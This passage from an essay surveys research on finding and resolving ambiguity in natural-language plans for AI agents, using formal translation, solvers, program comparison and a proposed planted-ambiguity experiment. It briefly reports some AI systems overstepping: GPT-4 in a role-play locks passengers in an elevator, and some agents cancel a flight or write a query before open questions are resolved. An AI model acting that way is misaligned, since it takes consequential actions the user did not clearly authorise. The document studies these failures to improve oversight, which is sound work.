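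With GPT-5, the checker gave no verdict on 6.9 percent of the translated plans and was right on 95.9 percent of the rest, which is about 89 percent of all plans. When asked directly whether each plan was valid, GPT-5 was right 99.6 percent of the time and took about a third as long. The formal step therefore made the verdicts less accurate on this benchmark, although it leaves a formal model that others can inspect. Ramani and colleagues also noticed that some formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan meant.

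Both readings of the log plan could easily pass a check of this kind. Suppose the goal is that no old or large log without an open ticket remains on the server. Both readings achieve this, but the permissive one also deletes A. The checker would flag that deletion only if somebody had already specified that linked logs must be kept.

Software can also hide an unclear step while preparing a plan for checking. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under constraints, compares model-written plans with actions defined in PDDL. On block-stacking puzzles with five constraints, half of DeepSeek R1's plans didn't fit the required format. The researchers matched the steps that didn't fit to the most similar PDDL actions so they could score the plans. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a step that matches no defined action is a good reason to ask before a real deletion.

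*VeriPlan* (2025) gives the user a larger role. Its software translates the user's constraints into temporal logic, then restates them in ordinary language for the user to confirm before the model checker runs. This should catch plain misunderstandings but may miss ambiguities, because the restated sentence can have the same two meanings as the original. For example, Priya might confirm "old or large logs with no open ticket" and still lose log A. Showing her log A itself would avoid this.

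Dantas and colleagues consider translation the bottleneck. On one benchmark of planning problems, 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL, but only 24.8 percent had the correct meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. Current models are probably much better, but a checker could still prove something about the wrong plan, which Dantas and colleagues call "false assurance".

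*LTLGuard* (2026) scored translations into temporal logic in two ways, once against a single expert's formula and once accepting other plausible readings. Many of the translations marked wrong under the strict scoring were plausible readings of the same sentence. An agent's developer would want to fix a mistranslation without bothering anyone, but should ask which meaning was intended when two different formulas are both faithful to the sentence.

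### Tests that look for ambiguity

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) measures how often models disagree about rules written for AI systems. In one of its examples, GPT-4 plays an elevator operator that must not harm people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. After a passenger says the city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 decides to lock a couple in the elevator to protect them.

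For the main experiment, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five other models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five models disagreed on more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed on more than 85 percent.

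The researchers then had a model rewrite five of the most disputed rules. Another model judged the results using 12 strategies adapted from legal interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. Disagreement fell sharply on 5,000 conversations held back for testing. For a rule about minimizing threats to humanity, the disagreement score fell from 0.413 to 0.033, where 0 means complete agreement.

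One rewrite shows how increasing agreement can weaken a rule. The original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new one requires it not to "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe follows the new rule but arguably breaks the old one, since it does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. Somebody who wanted models to speak out against torture would disagree, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewrite matches what the rule's author intended. Their score also mixes ambiguity with vagueness, and the rules govern conversations rather than plans.

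Software requirements are closer to plans, because they specify what a system does in particular conditions. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* reports a test on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A model translated each requirement five times, and a solver found that the translations differed for 12 of the requirements. One pair of requirements set different thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the solver identified exactly 200 mL/min as the case where the translations differed.

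A model then rewrote the 12 requirements until all five translations agreed. But the model may have chosen the wrong threshold for 200, and only an engineer who knows the machine can tell. The researchers also defined ambiguity as disagreement between translations, so their test can't show how many ambiguities it missed.

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecFix, a tool that looks for ambiguity by comparing programs instead of formulas. SpecFix has a model write 20 programs from one description, runs them all on the same inputs and groups those that give the same outputs. More than one group suggests that the description is ambiguous. SpecFix then changes the description to favour one group, preferably one that agrees with any worked examples in the text. On two programming benchmarks, it changed about 24 percent of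 the descriptions. The share of correct programs for those descriptions rose by about a third on average. For DeepSeek-V3 on one benchmark, for example, it rose from 46 to 67 percent.

The benchmarks had hidden tests for each program, so the improvement suggests that many of the changes recovered the intended meaning. It doesn't show how many of the changed descriptions were ambiguous. In a simpler method, GPT-4o decided for itself whether each description was ambiguous. It rewrote 83 percent of the descriptions in one benchmark, and the share of correct programs fell slightly. A method like that would produce many unnecessary questions if it were used on plans.

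Jia and colleagues also describe a mistake that looking for disagreement between programs would miss. A description asked for a program to remove "repeating" connections from a network, which could mean removing every copy of a repeated connection or keeping one. All 20 programs kept one, although a worked example in the description showed that the author wanted every copy removed. SpecFix found the mistake because the programs contradicted the example. A plan could include such examples too. If Priya had written "keep A" next to her request, any translation that deleted A would fail immediately.

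For some sentences, software can derive the possible readings from grammar. In *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026) studied robot instructions such as "reach B or reach C while avoiding A". This could mean that the robot must avoid A only on the way to C, or on the way to B too. The log plan has the same difficulty. Their software produces up to 40 grammatical analyses of an instruction, turns each into a formula and merges the duplicates.

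On 12 test sentences, the software found every reading that the researchers had listed by hand, including all 14 readings of the five ambiguous sentences. ChatGPT found 11 of the 14. The software gave one of the readings a probability of about one in 10,000, so repeated sampling at that rate would almost never produce it. The test was easy, since the researchers designed both the software and the sentences, and the software handles only a narrow range of instructions. The researchers suggest showing users the path the robot would take under each reading, which is equivalent to showing Priya log A.

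### Getting the question asked and answered

A system can find an ambiguity and still act without resolving it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes agents that write database queries. The researchers told an agent to list its questions for the user in order of importance, ask them and then write the query. The list improved the agent's questions, but it often wrote the query before all of them were answered. The list was only text in the conversation, so nothing forced the agent to return to it. The formal version of a plan should therefore be kept in separate software that blocks the plan from running while any question is open.

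The quality of the answers also matters. *OntoPlan* (2026) presents a robot planner that asks about unclear instructions before it plans. It reached the goal in eight of ten ambiguous tasks when users answered its questions, but in only one when every question got the same automatic reply.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents know when to stop. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is clear, and the other is the same except for a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as an ambiguous action or a missing detail. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it carries out the clear task and either refuses the other or asks about it, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right. Some agents noticed the problem too late. For example, they were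 told to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, and they cancelled before finding that there was no suitable seat. Stronger models have come out since, but general task ability didn't predict this skill well.

### How plans differ from laws

A plan is in some ways easier to clarify than a statute. The log plan runs once, so nobody loses useful flexibility if Priya decides today what "older" means. She also has the authority to do so, which the lawyers who helped code the French benefits usually lacked.

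The agent can often simulate the result too. It could list the files it would delete, but Priya probably wouldn't spot A in a list of 40,000, though she might in a list of three. The list would also follow only the agent's own reading, so it wouldn't mark A as doubtful. Comparing two formal versions picks out the files worth showing her. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, are hard to simulate because the result depends on how somebody reacts.

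The agent that wrote the plan can answer questions about it, whereas a court often has to guess what a legislature meant. But a language model may make up a plausible answer when asked. It is safer to ask the agent for a commitment, such as "I will keep A", and have software enforce it.

Letting the same model write and translate the plan is risky. If Priya said earlier in the conversation that she wants to protect linked logs, all the model's translations may protect them. Agreement among those translations would not show how another system would read the sentence without that context. A different model should translate the plan, using only the text that the reviewers see. Software can then compare the translation with the agent's planned commands.

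It may also help to have one of the models look for a second reading. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) applies this to database questions. One agent picks the most likely reading, and a second looks for a different one that the wording fully supports. This could reduce ambiguity collapse, though the second agent can miss a reading too.

Many requests to agents are vaguer than the log plan. If Priya writes "Clean up the server", the main difficulty is that she hasn't decided what counts as clean. As *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) puts it, an ambiguous goal leaves the criteria for completion unknown. The agent could propose "Delete old logs until 20 percent of the disk is free", which is precise enough to formalize. But the agent supplied those details, and Priya may approve the figure without thinking about it.

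The formal version can also describe the world wrongly. Suppose a colleague mentions log C in a comment on an open ticket but never adds a formal link. The ticket database has no link, so the agent deletes C, as the plan allows. A solver also would not detect that the plan left out something important, such as making a backup or keeping logs that a court has ordered the company to preserve, because a plan can be consistent without these steps.

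The effort of translation matters more for plans than for laws. Weeks of coding can be reasonable for a law that decides millions of claims, but an agent may write hundreds of plans a day and use each one once. Models can translate these plans cheaply, but people's attention is scarcer, and *Agentic Path Maps* notes that many users don't want to watch an agent work. If the software asks Priya about every vague word, she will probably start approving everything.

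### An experiment with planted ambiguities

These studies don't show whether formalizing a plan finds more ambiguities than reading it carefully. An experiment could test this with pairs of plans, like the tasks that Liu and colleagues wrote. Researchers would start with perhaps 200 clear plans for a simulated server, calendar or database. For each, they would write a second version with one planted ambiguity of a known kind:

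- a condition that could cover one item or several
- a word such as "it" that could refer to two things
- a missing date or unit
- steps whose order the plan doesn't specify

Each planted ambiguity would come with a distinguishing case. Several people who hadn't written the plans would check that the text supports both results and that the clear versions have only one reading. The people planting the ambiguities shouldn't know how the tools work, or they may plant the kinds that the tools are good at finding.

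The researchers would then assign the plans at random to different methods, so that no reviewer sees both versions of a plan:

| Method | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|
| Careful reading by a person | The plan and a fixed amount of time |
| Careful reading by a model | The model's list of unclear points |
| Simulation | A list of what the agent would do |
| Formalization by the author | Distinguishing cases from the model that wrote the plan |
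| Independent formalization | Distinguishing cases from several other models and a solver |

The reading model should get as much computing time as the translating models. Otherwise, formalization might win only because it had more attempts.

A method would count as detecting an ambiguity if it led to a question whose answer shows which of the two readings is meant. A vague question such as "Are you sure about the logs?" wouldn't count. A question about a clear plan would be a false alarm if its answer made no difference to the result or was already in the text. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) is a useful precedent for this grading. Its system reports a doubtful phrase, a question and two possible readings before it writes any code. The researchers separated useful questions from partly useful ones, which include questions about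 choices the instructions had already specified.

False alarms could easily outnumber real discoveries. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans contain an ambiguity that matters, and a method finds 80 percent of them but raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the clear plans. Reviewers would get 40 useful questions and 95 useless ones. If the false-alarm rate were 2 percent, there would be only 19 useless ones. The researchers should therefore record how many minutes of a person's time each discovery takes, as well as the computing cost.

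They should also run the plans after the reviewers answer and check whether the right files, appointments or records remain, because a method might produce a good question about A and then translate Priya's answer incorrectly.

To be worth using, formalization would have to find ambiguities that careful reading misses, without raising too many false alarms. If a model that only reads the plan does as well, there is little reason to use a formal language to find ambiguity, though it could still help enforce the approved plan. The results might depend on the kind of ambiguity. Solvers seem well suited to conditions that could cover one item or several, while an experienced engineer may be better at noticing that nobody has specified which date to use.

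Planted ambiguities may be easier to find than natural ones, so the researchers should add a sample of real plans from companies that use agents. Nobody would know in advance how many ambiguities the real plans contain, but the researchers could pool the findings from all the methods, have independent judges check them, and see which confirmed ambiguities each method missed.
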